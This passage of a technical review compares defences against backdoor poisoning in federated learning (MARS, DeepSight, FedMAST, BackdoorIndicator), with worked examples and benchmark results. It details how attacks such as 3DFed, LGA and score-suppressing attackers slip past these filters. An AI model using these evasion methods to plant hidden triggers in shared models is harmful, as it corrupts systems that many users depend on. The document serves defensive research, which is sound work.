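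The server then splits the lists into two groups with k-means, which normally uses Euclidean distance to compare lists position by position. Two backdoored models may have their highest scores in different neurons, so their lists can be far apart by this measure even if they contain similar values.

MARS uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which compares two distributions by how far their values would have to move to match. For two lists of equal length, the server can sort both lists, take the absolute difference at each position, and average the differences. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with three short lists:

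- first backdoored model: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- second backdoored model: 5, 5, 3, 2, 2
- honest model: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

The second list, sorted, is 2, 2, 3, 5, 5. It differs from the first list by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.40. The first list differs from the honest one by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.00. The second list differs from the honest one by 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4, an average of 2.40.

| Distance | Between the backdoored models | First backdoored and honest | Second backdoored and honest |
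|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Cosine | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance places the two backdoored models closest together, because it ignores the order within each list. If the server sorted the lists first, the Euclidean distance between the backdoored models would fall to 1.41 and would also group them correctly.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the server made no errors when it used the Wasserstein distance. With Euclidean distance, it caught 35% of the malicious models and rejected 51% of the honest ones. Cosine distance gave similar results to Euclidean distance.

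The drawback of ignoring order is that the distance also ignores which layer a score came from. If one layer's scores rise and another's fall by the same amounts, the changes can cancel out.

### Choosing which group to trust

K-means forms two groups even when every model is honest, so the server averages the lists in each group to find the group's centre and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two centres. If the distance is below 0.03, the server accepts all the models. Otherwise it accepts only the group whose centre has the smaller total, since backdoored models should have higher scores.

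This rule doesn't depend on group size. It relies on malicious models having higher scores, whereas most earlier defences rely on honest clients being the majority. In principle, MARS can therefore pick out a single honest model among many malicious ones.

Wan and colleagues tested the threshold on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the server wrongly rejected 42.7% of the models at a threshold of 0.01, 8.2% at 0.02, and none at 0.03 or above. Under attack, it made no errors with any threshold from 0.01 to 1, but missed more than a third of the malicious models at 3. They conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to this setting, but their default is at the lower edge of the safe range, so honest models that varied slightly more could cause false alarms. A value such as 0.1 would have left more margin for such variation in this test.

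### MARS's own results

The main experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In each round the server chose 20 clients, always including four malicious ones. The data were unevenly distributed among the clients. The experiments used a small network for MNIST's handwritten digits and a deeper one, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The three attacks were model replacement, CerP, and 3DFed. In model replacement, the attacker multiplies the update, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. CerP adjusts the trigger during training and keeps the poisoned models close to honest ones. 3DFed also limits the changes to the weights. It adds noise to make the malicious updates less alike, submits decoy models, and plants signals in its updates that let the attacker tell whether the server accepted them.

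MARS rejected all the malicious models in all nine combinations of dataset and attack. It rejected no honest models in eight of them and 3.62% in the ninth, the 3DFed attack on MNIST. With 16 honest models per round, it wrongly rejected about one model every two rounds in that case. In the same experiments, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator caught none of the malicious models that 3DFed produced on CIFAR-10.

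The next table gives the attack success rates with plain averaging, followed by those with MARS.

| Dataset | Model replacement | CerP | 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7%, 9.7% | 88.3%, 9.7% | 77.2%, 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 9.4% | 93.7%, 10.0% | 96.8%, 9.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100%, 1.0% | 100%, 1.2% | 100%, 1.0% |

The remaining rates of about 10% and 1% don't indicate a surviving backdoor, because Wan and colleagues include pictures that already belong to the attacker's chosen label. These make up 10% of the pictures when there are ten labels and 1% when there are 100.

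In the 3DFed test on CIFAR-10, MARS made no errors at any tested share of malicious clients, from 0% to 95%. At 95%, only one of the 20 clients in a round is honest, so no method that trusts the larger group could succeed. With MARS, the new global model is the honest client's local model. Main-task accuracy was still 83.0%, compared with 85.3% when all the clients were honest.

Detection was also perfect at four levels of unevenness in the clients' data. Against the striped-wall backdoor, MARS lowered the attack success rate from 80% to 0%. This backdoor is a useful test because the stripes are part of the original scene rather than added to a finished picture, which makes even the ideal measurement hard to define.

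Tests on film reviews and ImageNet showed that the method can work on text and larger images. The ImageNet test used only model replacement because Wan and colleagues couldn't get the other two attacks to work there. On CIFAR-10, the server needed about 6.6 seconds per round with the method, compared with 2.1 seconds for plain averaging.

These results are strong, but the paper doesn't show how much they vary between runs. Wan and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes the comparison between defences fairer but gives little evidence of how often MARS would make mistakes with other seeds.

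It is also unclear how specific the score is to backdoors. In another test, the attackers made small changes to their weights to reduce the global model's accuracy, without planting a trigger. MARS again rejected every malicious model and no honest ones. This makes MARS more useful as a defence, but it suggests that unusual weights in general can produce a high score, so a high score is weak evidence that a trigger exists.

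### When low scores belong to the attackers

To save time, the standard version of MARS doesn't score fully connected layers, such as the output layer of ResNet-18. When Wan and colleagues tested attackers who change only that layer, MARS accepted every malicious model and rejected every honest one. This was probably because honest training had raised the scores in the other layers, while the attackers had left those layers unchanged.

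The attack itself failed, even with plain averaging, apparently because the unchanged layers produced nearly the same values with and without the trigger. When the attackers also changed earlier layers, the backdoor became stronger and MARS detected all of their models. A version of MARS that scored every layer also detected all the malicious models in the first attack, but it rejected a quarter of the honest ones.

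Attackers who knew the measure posed a more serious problem, because they trained their models to have low scores as well as a backdoor. When the training favored low scores only weakly, MARS still detected all the malicious models. When it favored them more strongly, the malicious models' scores fell below those of the honest models, and MARS rejected nearly all the honest models and accepted all the malicious ones.

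The attack success rate was then 100%, but main-task accuracy was 10%. With ten labels, this means that the network gave the attacker's label to every picture, so users would notice at once that the global model was ruined. The test shows that the rule for choosing a group can fail completely, but not that an attacker can combine low scores with a hidden backdoor and normal accuracy.

The malicious models' scores now differed from the honest models' scores in the opposite direction, so k-means still separated the two groups. Wan and colleagues therefore changed the last step so that the server kept the larger group. This version detected every malicious model and rejected no honest ones at every level of pressure they tested.

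The repaired version again assumes that most submitted models are honest. In the test with 95% malicious clients, it would keep the attackers' models and reject the only honest one. It can handle attackers who suppress their scores if they are a minority, while the original version can handle a malicious majority that doesn't suppress its scores. Neither version protects against a malicious majority that knows the measure, and the server can't determine from the two groups alone which rule to use.

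## Combining several measurements into a decision to accept or reject

The attackers who reversed MARS's decision had to control only one kind of score. DeepSight combines several measurements, so the others can make up for a mistake in one. It uses threshold exceedings to flag individual models as suspicious and three other measurements to sort the models into clusters. The server accepts or rejects each cluster as a whole. It then shrinks any accepted update that is too long and averages the results.

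### Three measures of similarity

Rieger and colleagues cluster the models because a flag on a single model can be wrong. Clients with similar data should produce similar models, and similar models should get the same verdict. The server can therefore correct a wrong flag by looking at the models that resemble the flagged one. It measures similarity in three ways:

- NEUPs, which give each label's share of the changes in the output layer;
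- DDifs, which compare a local model's outputs on random inputs with the global model's;
- the cosine distance between the changes in the output layer's biases.

For example, a classifier with three labels gives a list of three changes. Suppose client A raised the first label, with changes of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, and client B raised the second, with changes of −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. The cosine distance between them is 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. Cosine distance takes into account whether changes are positive or negative, which NEUPs ignore.

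The measurements overlap, however, because all except DDifs come from the output layer alone.

### How HDBSCAN forms clusters

The server sorts the models with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for crowded regions. As McInnes and Healy (2017) explain in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, it works roughly as follows:

1. For each point, it measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. This distance is small in a crowded region.
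2. It redefines the distance between two points as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and the two neighbour distances from step 1. This moves isolated points further from everything else.
3. It starts with all the points in one group and gradually lowers the distance at which two points count as connected, so the group breaks up.
4. It ignores fragments below a minimum cluster size.
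5. It keeps the groups that hold together over the widest range of scales, and leaves the remaining points unassigned as "noise".

HDBSCAN doesn't require the user to choose the number of clusters. Suppose seven models, each reduced to one number, lie at 1, 1.1, 1.2, 5, 5.1, 5.3 and 20. K-means with two groups puts the model at 20 in its own group and the other six together. HDBSCAN can find the two tight groups and leave the model at 20 unassigned.

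Rieger and colleagues found the same weakness in a test on network traffic. A few malicious models differed strongly from all the others, and k-means grouped the remaining poisoned models with the honest ones, while HDBSCAN separated them.

An earlier defence, *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), used HDBSCAN as an outlier filter. It sets the minimum cluster size to just over half of the clients, so there can be only one cluster, and the server rejects every model outside it. DeepSight allows many clusters of different sizes, so it does not reject an honest client just because its unusual data sets it far apart from the others.

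### From five clusterings to one

The server runs HDBSCAN five times: once on the cosine distances, once on the NEUPs, and once on each of the three sets of DDifs. These measurements have different scales, so averaging them directly would make little sense. Instead, the server looks only at cluster membership. For each clustering, the distance between two models is 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they aren't. It averages the three DDif distances first, and then averages the result with the other two:

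combined distance = [cosine + NEUP + (DDif₁ + DDif₂ + DDif₃) / 3] / 3

The table shows four invented pairs of models.

| Pair | Cosine | NEUPs | DDifs | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned models | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two honest models with similar data | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.11 |
| Honest and poisoned, only DDifs differ | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Honest and poisoned, most measurements differ | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.89 |

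The server runs HDBSCAN once more on the combined distances to get the final clusters. One measurement can be enough to separate the poisoned models from the honest ones, even if the others don't. If only the DDifs separate them, but do so every time, the distance is 0 within each group and 0.33 between them, and HDBSCAN can still find two clusters. One measurement that splits honest models unnecessarily can also break them into smaller clusters. Rieger and colleagues accept this because they consider too many clusters safer than clusters that mix honest and poisoned models.

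The paper doesn't specify how to treat models that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned. The usual software labels all such points −1, so a literal implementation would treat them as one cluster. Honest clients with unusual data could then be accepted or rejected together with unrelated outliers.

Small errors in this step can also distort comparisons. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for the 3DFed attack miscalculates DeepSight's cluster distances, and they report that this greatly weakened detection. Any test that reuses this code would make DeepSight look worse than it is.

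### The vote within each cluster

The server rejects a cluster if at least a third of its models are flagged. If three models in a cluster of ten are flagged, the share is 30%, so the server accepts all ten, including the flagged ones. If four are flagged, the share is 40%, so it rejects all ten, including the six unflagged ones. Rieger and colleagues chose a third instead of a half because a poisoned model is more likely to go unflagged than an honest one is to be flagged.

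The benefit of voting depends on cluster size. Suppose the server flags 60% of poisoned models and 10% of honest ones, and its errors are independent.

| Models in the cluster | Flags needed to reject it | Chance of rejection if all are poisoned | Chance of rejection if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 94% | 27% |
| 10 | 4 | 95% | 1% |

With ten models, the vote makes both kinds of error much rarer. With three, it catches more poisoned clusters but also rejects more honest ones, because a single wrong flag is enough to reject a cluster.

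In practice the errors won't be independent, because honest clients with the same few labels are likely to form a cluster and to have similarly low counts of threshold exceedings. The server may then flag all of them, in which case the vote can't correct the errors.

The vote also depends on clusters that separate poisoned models from honest ones. If a cluster contains four poisoned models that were flagged and nine honest ones that were not, the flagged share is 31% and the server accepts all 13. If it contains only seven honest models, the share is 36% and the server rejects all 11.

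### Clipping and the last round

The server then clips the accepted updates to the median length of all updates in the round, a rule DeepSight takes from Nguyen and colleagues. They observed that honest updates get shorter as training progresses, so a fixed limit would soon be too high.

Suppose five updates have lengths of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 5.0. The limit is the median, 1.0, so the server scales the fourth update by 0.71 and the fifth by 0.2. The median includes rejected models, so the limit stays the same even if the filter has already rejected the longest update. As long as most clients are honest, the median lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates.

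Clipping affects honest clients too. Up to half of the updates are longer than the median by definition, and many of those will come from honest clients. Clients whose data differ most from what the global model has learned probably send longer updates, and clipping reduces their influence.

In the last round of training, the server instead clips all the models, including those it would otherwise reject, averages each cluster separately, and sends each client its own cluster's model. A backdoor that escaped the filter in that round should then reach only the attacker's clients. If the global model already contained a backdoor, the honest clients' last round of training might also remove it from their clusters' models.

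This protection has limits. An honest client in the same cluster as the attackers still receives their backdoor, and a client in a small cluster benefits from few other clients' work in that round. The protection also requires a last round, so a service that trains continuously and releases the global model along the way would have to decide when to use it.

### What each measurement contributes

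Rieger and colleagues tested filters that each used one part of DeepSight. Three each clustered the models by a single measurement and rejected the outliers. A fourth used only the flags from threshold exceedings. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each filter rejected in seven of the 20 tests. All but the first of these tests used traffic from household devices.

| Test | Cosine | DDifs | NEUPs | Flags only | All combined |
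|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station, 10% poisoned data | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Weather station, very small training steps | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station, three backdoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Smart plug, 10% poisoned data | 0% | 100% | 100% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Camera, 10% poisoned data | 16.7% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
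| Camera, 50% poisoned data | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 63.3% | 100% |

DDifs got 0% in text prediction because the filter classified the poisoned models as the normal group and the honest ones as outliers. Honest Reddit users write about different things, so their models differed a lot, while the poisoned models were very similar. The same clusters are useful in DeepSight because its vote relies on poisoned models being grouped tightly together.

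The smart plug shows how much the vote can add. The flags caught 36.7% of the poisoned models, or 11 of 30. If all 30 were in one cluster, the flagged share was just over a third, so the server rejected the whole cluster. With two fewer flags, it would have accepted all of them.

But clustering by NEUPs alone also caught every poisoned model in all 20 tests, so these results don't show that DeepSight needs its other measurements to detect attacks. Those measurements might reduce false alarms, since an outlier filter tends to reject unusual honest clients, but the comparison doesn't include false positive rates.

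### Does a strong backdoor give itself away?

If the adversary's dilemma holds, the filter will catch strong backdoors, and clipping and averaging will neutralise weak ones. Rieger and colleagues tested this on network traffic by varying the poisoned data rate from 5% to 100%. At 5%, the filter detected no poisoned models. At 8% and at 10%, it missed 6 of 25. It never rejected an honest model, and the attack success rate was 0% at every setting. In a related test on three devices, clipping alone stopped the attack at low poisoned data rates but failed at high ones.

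This pattern fits the prediction, although the results aren't fully consistent. In the component tests, DeepSight caught every poisoned model from the weather station at a poisoned data rate of 10%. In the sweep, which apparently used the same device, it missed almost a quarter of them at that rate.

A more direct test measured each layer of the defence separately. The attackers trained the network to accept traffic from one or more phases of a Mirai malware infection, with a poisoned data rate of 65%. Each phase counted as a separate backdoor. The table gives attack success rates after ten rounds, averaged over nine types of device.

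| Defence | 1 backdoor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filtering only | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

A single backdoor was easy to plant, and clipping hardly weakened it, but the filter removed it completely. With 13 backdoors, clipping provided most of the protection. The filter was almost useless, presumably because the attack data were varied enough to look ordinary. Against four backdoors, filtering only lowered the success rate from 41.7% to 30.4%, though an appendix to the paper describes it as "still effective".

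With three backdoors, neither layer was sufficient alone. Filtering reduced the attack's success rate by about seven percentage points and clipping by 17, but together they reduced it to 0.6%. The filter may have removed enough poisoned models that the remaining clipped updates no longer added up to a backdoor. Or each layer may have stopped the attack on different devices, which the averages would not show. Either way, the result is good evidence that the two layers compensate for each other on this kind of data.

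Nguyen and colleagues provide separate evidence from a test with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. The malicious clients poisoned between 5% and 20% of their data. With filtering alone, the attack success rate was 100%. The published rates imply that the filter accepted all 80 malicious models and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. The complete defence rejected only about five of the malicious models, but the attack success rate fell to 0%.

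Backdoors faint enough to pass a filter can therefore be dangerous if many clients send them, but later steps can still stop them. However, this defence also adds random noise to the global model, and Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise with stopping the attack. DeepSight doesn't add noise, so the test supports the general idea more than DeepSight's version of it.

Rieger and colleagues also tested several attackers who knew DeepSight and adapted to it, and the attack success rate never exceeded about 1%. In some of these tests, the filter missed some of the poisoned models or one of its measurements failed, but the rest of the defence compensated.

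Rieger and colleagues estimate that an attacker facing clipping must poison at least 20% of the training data, which should make the malicious models detectable. This prediction held less well in an independent test on CIFAR-10, where Dao and colleagues poisoned about 31% of the data and DeepSight caught only 10.4% of the malicious models. The attack success rate was 68.2% with DeepSight and 58.2% without a defence.

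### Running time

Filtering and combining 100 network-traffic models took 1.15 minutes on a server with 20 processor cores and four graphics cards. The same steps took 1.06 minutes for ten image classifiers and 6.02 minutes for 100 text-prediction models. The text models had about 20 million weights each, compared with 300,000 for the traffic models.

For the text models, computing DDifs took almost all of the time, while computing the distances between all pairs of models took less than a second. The time for DDifs grows in proportion to the number of models, and the time for pairwise distances grows with the square of that number. With 1,000 text models, DDifs would take almost an hour without parallel computing, and the pairwise distances would take less than two minutes. The pairwise distances would therefore become a problem only with far more clients.

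### FedMAST: structure, history and agreement

Later defences combine more measurements. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) checks six, one after another, so an attacker has to satisfy all six at once. FedMAST (Subramanian and colleagues, September 2026) uses 22 features of each update, in five families.

| Family | Examples |
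|---|---|
| Size and distance | Length of the update; distance from the round's average and from past updates |
| Direction | Angle between the update and the average of the other clients' updates |
| Balance between layers | The output layer's share of the total change |
| Shape | Whether a few patterns or extreme values dominate a layer's changes |
| Consistency across layers | Whether a layer changed in the usual direction; how evenly the changes spread over the labels |

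The server calculates all of these from the models' weights and never runs the models. FedMAST therefore tests combining evidence, but not comparing outputs. The measurement closest to DeepSight's is the last example in the table, the entropy of the changes in the output layer. Entropy is high when the changes spread evenly over the labels and low when a few labels dominate. In the earlier ten-label example of threshold exceedings, it would be about 2.29 for the evenly spread changes and 1.79 for the concentrated ones.

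For each feature, the server measures how unusual a client is in the current round:

z = (client's value − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is again the median distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the values follow a normal distribution. From these z-values the server calculates three scores:

- The round score averages the two most extreme z-values in each family and takes the highest of the five averages.
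- The pair score looks at four pairs of features that, according to Subramanian and colleagues, should stay consistent in honest updates.
- The history score compares the client's z-values with those of updates that the server accepted in the past.

Each score has its own threshold, which adapts to the scores in the round. The server normally rejects an update if at least two of its three scores exceed their thresholds.

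One pair is the update's distance from past updates and the size of the change in a late layer. An attacker might keep the whole update close to past ones but concentrate the change in that layer. The score for a pair is √(z₁² + z₂²), and the server uses the highest of the four scores.

This formula doesn't measure whether two features move together. Z-values of 2.5 and 2.5 give a score of 3.5, and so do 2.5 and −2.5, although only the second pair would be unusual for features that normally rise and fall together. Z-values of 3.5 and 0 also give the same score. The formula usefully gives a high score to two moderately unusual values, but it doesn't account for the relationship that motivated the pairs.

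The three scores also use overlapping features. The four pairs use eight of the 22 features in the round score, and the history score uses the same features. Agreement between two scores is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests.

A fourth score follows each client over time. The changes in a layer form a table of numbers, which mathematics can break down into simple patterns of different strengths. The server measures whether one pattern dominates or many contribute, and compares this with the other clients. It then updates the client's running score:

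new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3 × current value

A small deviation can disappear in the noise of one round but become visible over several rounds if it always has the same sign. After a client has taken part five times, the server can reject it for this score alone if the score is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of the eligible clients' scores. This rule can flag up to about 15% of eligible clients even when all of them are honest.

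The server also checks the round as a whole, for example by testing whether the accepted updates are further from past ones than the rejected updates are. If a round looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each weight instead of the average and doesn't add the round to its history.

All this requires stable client identities, which can be pseudonyms. In the main tests, the server also started with a history of 50 attack-free rounds.

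### What FedMAST achieved

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against six published attacks on CIFAR-10. The server chose ten of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, and the clients' data were only mildly uneven. The researchers compared FedMAST with one or two other defences for each attack, but not with DeepSight. The next table gives attack success rates over the last 100 rounds for FedMAST and the better of the other defences.

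| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Attack success, best other defence | Attack success, FedMAST | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 1 | 85.7% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 94.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 100% | 1.0% | 0% | 15.4% |
| LGA | 3 | 94.7% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| DBA | 4 | 89.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 4.2% |
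| 3DFed | 3 | 85.3% | 1.2% | 0% | 9.8% |

Main-task accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 95.8%. FedMAST also rejected every malicious update from an attack that Subramanian and colleagues designed against it, and the attack success rate was about 1%. The extra work added about 2.7 seconds per round, or 9% of total running time.

The defense's results depend on the median as well as the filter. While attackers were active, the server replaced the average with the median in at least 56% of rounds for every attack, including 98% for LGA and 100% for DBA. The comparison doesn't include a version that always uses the median, so it is hard to judge how much each part contributes.

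The tests of single scores support combining measurements more strongly than DeepSight's did, because no single score handled both the LGA and 3DFed attacks. In LGA, malicious clients imitate the direction of honest updates layer by layer. The round, pair and history scores each flagged fewer than 2% of these updates, while the running score flagged 89%. Against 3DFed, the first three scores flagged every malicious update and the running score flagged none.

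Removing the running score reduced detection of LGA during the attack from 99.7% to 29.6% and raised the attack success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%. Removing the pairs mattered much less, reducing detection of constrain-and-scale from 99% to 92% and raising the attack success rate from 1.5% to 1.8%.

These results fit the argument that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor leaves another. But Subramanian and colleagues designed the running score with LGA-type attacks in mind, so its success against LGA doesn't show how it would handle unanticipated attacks. They also leave for future work attackers who train directly against the score or keep returning under new identities.

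FedMAST became less reliable with more attackers. When five of the ten clients in each round used LGA, the attack success rate averaged 8.2% and was 14.3% in the final round. In a test with one malicious client per round, FedMAST rejected most malicious updates even without a clean history. The server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate reached about 20%, but it rejected all 98 that followed.

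The main drawback is that wrongful rejections are concentrated among a few honest clients. Across the six attacks, five clients accounted for a third of all wrongly rejected updates, although they supplied only 6.5% of honest updates. The server rejected 69% of their updates, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In the LGA test, the clients with the most false alarms had about the same mix of labels as everyone else, so concentrated labels don't explain the errors. The running score might explain them, because it carries a client's past deviations into later rounds, which can lead the server to reject the same client repeatedly.

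## How well the methods detect backdoors in published and independent tests

A defence's designers choose the attacks, data and settings for its first tests. DeepSight made no detection errors in its two main tests, but in other tests it has caught anywhere from nearly every malicious model to none. BackdoorIndicator's results vary just as widely.

### DeepSight's own tests

For their first main test in DeepSight, Rieger and colleagues used the next-word predictor for Reddit posts and followed the setup of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, with 100 clients in each round, ten of them malicious. The attack began after 5,000 rounds of honest training. The second used traffic from a smart weather station, split among 100 simulated clients. Twenty-five were malicious, and half of their data taught the backdoor. In both tests the attackers multiplied their updates and trained their models to stay close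 to the global model.

The table compares DeepSight with three other defences. FLGuard is an early version of FLAME, and NPV is the negative predictive value.

| Defence | Text: attack success | Text: precision | Text: NPV | Traffic: attack success | Traffic: precision | Traffic: NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – | 100% | – | – |
| Krum | 100% | 9.1% | 0% | 100% | 24.2% | 0% |
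| FoolsGold | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32.7% | 84.4% |
| FLGuard | 0% | 20.4% | 100% | 0% | 59.5% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

FLGuard also stopped both attacks, but it rejected many honest models. In the text test, there were ten malicious models and its precision was 20.4%, so it rejected about 49 models, 39 of them honest. Main-task accuracy was 21.7% with FLGuard and 22.6% with DeepSight.

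FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates, worked on Reddit data, where honest users write about different things. On the weather station's traffic, many honest clients had similar data, and going by the published rates, FoolsGold rejected 37 of the 75 honest models and missed seven of the 25 malicious ones.

Rieger and colleagues also tested DeepSight on variations of the network traffic attack. It made no errors when the attackers trained for between one and 100 passes through their data, or when they controlled up to 45% of the clients. In the text test, it also detected every malicious model in DBA, a distributed attack that had a success rate of 64.5% without a defence. Most of these tests, however, are variations on a single attack.

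Detection was weaker on some other devices and on images. The filter accepted every model from the Ednet Gateway and every model in the CIFAR-10 test with one label per client, so the negative predictive values were just the shares of honest models, 75% and 80%. The rest of the defence still stopped both attacks, so a low attack success rate does not show that the filter found the malicious models.

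### An independent test on CIFAR-10

Dao and colleagues built the BackFed benchmark because studies of backdoors in federated learning used such different settings that their results were hard to compare. For CIFAR-10, they simulated 100 clients with moderately uneven data and gave the attacker control of ten. The server chose ten clients at random in each round. Each malicious client it chose poisoned 20 of the 64 images in every training batch.

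The network first trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers, until it reached about 74% accuracy. Each defence then ran for 300 rounds without an attack and then 300 with one. The attack success rates in the table are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Attack | Plain averaging: attack success | DeepSight: precision | DeepSight: recall | DeepSight: attack success | BackdoorIndicator: precision | BackdoorIndicator: recall | BackdoorIndicator: attack success |
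|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| DBA | 37.8% | 11.4% | 16.6% | 24.3% | 13.7% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 49.7% | 13.6% | 99.2% | 24.4% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 96.9% | 12.9% | 93.5% | 17.2% |
| IBA | 100% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 100% | 13.5% | 99.3% | 100% |

A precision of 6.7% is worse than the precision of about 15% that a filter would have if it rejected models at random. On average, one of the ten models in a round is malicious, but about 33% of rounds have none. Dao and colleagues measure precision only in the other 67%, which have an average of 1/0.67 = 1.49 malicious models out of ten.

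DeepSight's precision and recall imply that it rejected about a quarter of the honest models but only a tenth of the malicious ones, which slightly increased the attacker's share of the average. This might help explain why the attack success rate was ten percentage points higher than with plain averaging, although a gap of this size could also reflect differences between single runs. DeepSight had a lower attack success rate than plain averaging against DBA and about the same rate against the other three attacks.

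BackdoorIndicator's recall was much higher, at 100%, but its precision was only 13.7%, again no higher than chance. It must therefore have rejected almost every model. Dao and colleagues also found that, in rounds without malicious clients, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1% of the honest models and DeepSight rejected 25.6%. The published table doesn't name the dataset for these false-alarm rates, but they fit the CIFAR-10 results and not those for the paper's other image dataset.

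Rejecting almost every update can stop a backdoor, because the global model hardly changes. But if a malicious update is accepted, few honest ones are left to dilute it. In the test with a fixed trigger, the rates imply that about a third or more of the updates BackdoorIndicator accepted were malicious, compared with about one in seven without a filter. This is probably why the attack success rate rose to 81.6%. The defence also slowed ordinary learning. Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 61.3% with BackdoorIndicator, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging and 73.7% for DeepSight.

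Multi-Krum, the version of Krum that keeps several updates, had the best results, with precision and recall between 82% and 85% for all five attacks. But Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious models in each round, and it rejected exactly that many. Its precision and recall were therefore necessarily equal, and it couldn't raise a false alarm in a round without attackers. Even with this information, Multi-Krum left attack success rates of 60.5% for A3FL and 100% for IBA.

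Detecting malicious models may not be enough to stop an attack. BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.3% of IBA's malicious models, but the attack still always succeeded, probably because the global model already responds to such triggers.

### Better results on handwritten characters

In the same benchmark, DeepSight's results are very different on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters with 62 labels. Each of the 3,550 clients holds one person's handwriting. The server chooses 30 clients per round, and rejecting clients at random would have a precision of about 10%.

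| Attack | DeepSight: precision | DeepSight: recall | BackdoorIndicator: precision | BackdoorIndicator: recall | Multi-Krum: precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.1% | 93.7% | 29.5% | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| DBA | 59.8% | 93.7% | 19.5% | 24.0% | 36.8% |
| Edge-case | 38.0% | 56.7% | 24.5% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| A3FL | 56.5% | 93.7% | 26.9% | 32.1% | 13.9% |
| IBA | 7.8% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 36.5% | 0.2% |

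DeepSight was clearly the best detector for every attack except IBA. Against the fixed trigger, its precision and recall imply that it rejected only about 8% of the honest models. Multi-Krum did much worse here than on CIFAR-10, although the server again supplied the number of models to reject.

In the main part of their paper, Dao and colleagues discuss only the CIFAR-10 detection results and conclude that DeepSight offers partial protection at best. The FEMNIST results, in an appendix, don't support such a general conclusion. They also make it unlikely that a basic error in the benchmark's version of DeepSight caused the poor CIFAR-10 results.

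The benchmark also includes text. Dao and colleagues attacked a next-word predictor with the pasta sentence, and the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. They reported only how well the attack worked, so their results don't show whether DeepSight's perfect result on text can be repeated.

### DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator in the MARS experiments

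Wan and colleagues compared MARS with both defences. Four of the 20 clients in each round were malicious, and the data were less uneven than in BackFed. The table gives DeepSight's results. Without a defence, attack success rates ranged from 77% to 100%.

| Dataset | Attack | Malicious models rejected | Honest models rejected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 0% | 6.3% | 99.9% |
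| CIFAR-10 | CerP | 10.0% | 40.0% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3DFed | 0% | 6.3% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | Model replacement | 0% | 6.3% | 22.8% |
| MNIST | CerP | 100% | 37.5% | 9.8% |
| MNIST | 3DFed | 0% | 6.3% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Model replacement | 0% | 6.3% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CerP | 97.5% | 56.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3DFed | 20.0% | 25.0% | 10.6% |

DeepSight caught nearly all of CerP's poisoned models on two datasets, but it also rejected between 38% and 57% of the honest models. On CIFAR-10, it detected almost none of the poisoned models, which is similar to BackFed's results.

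It is harder to explain why DeepSight detected none of the attackers who used model replacement here. Multiplying an update doesn't change its NEUPs, and DeepSight detected every attacker who did this in its own two main tests, so the multiplication alone can't be the reason. Clipping seems to have helped on MNIST and CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate was well below the almost 100% reached without a defence.

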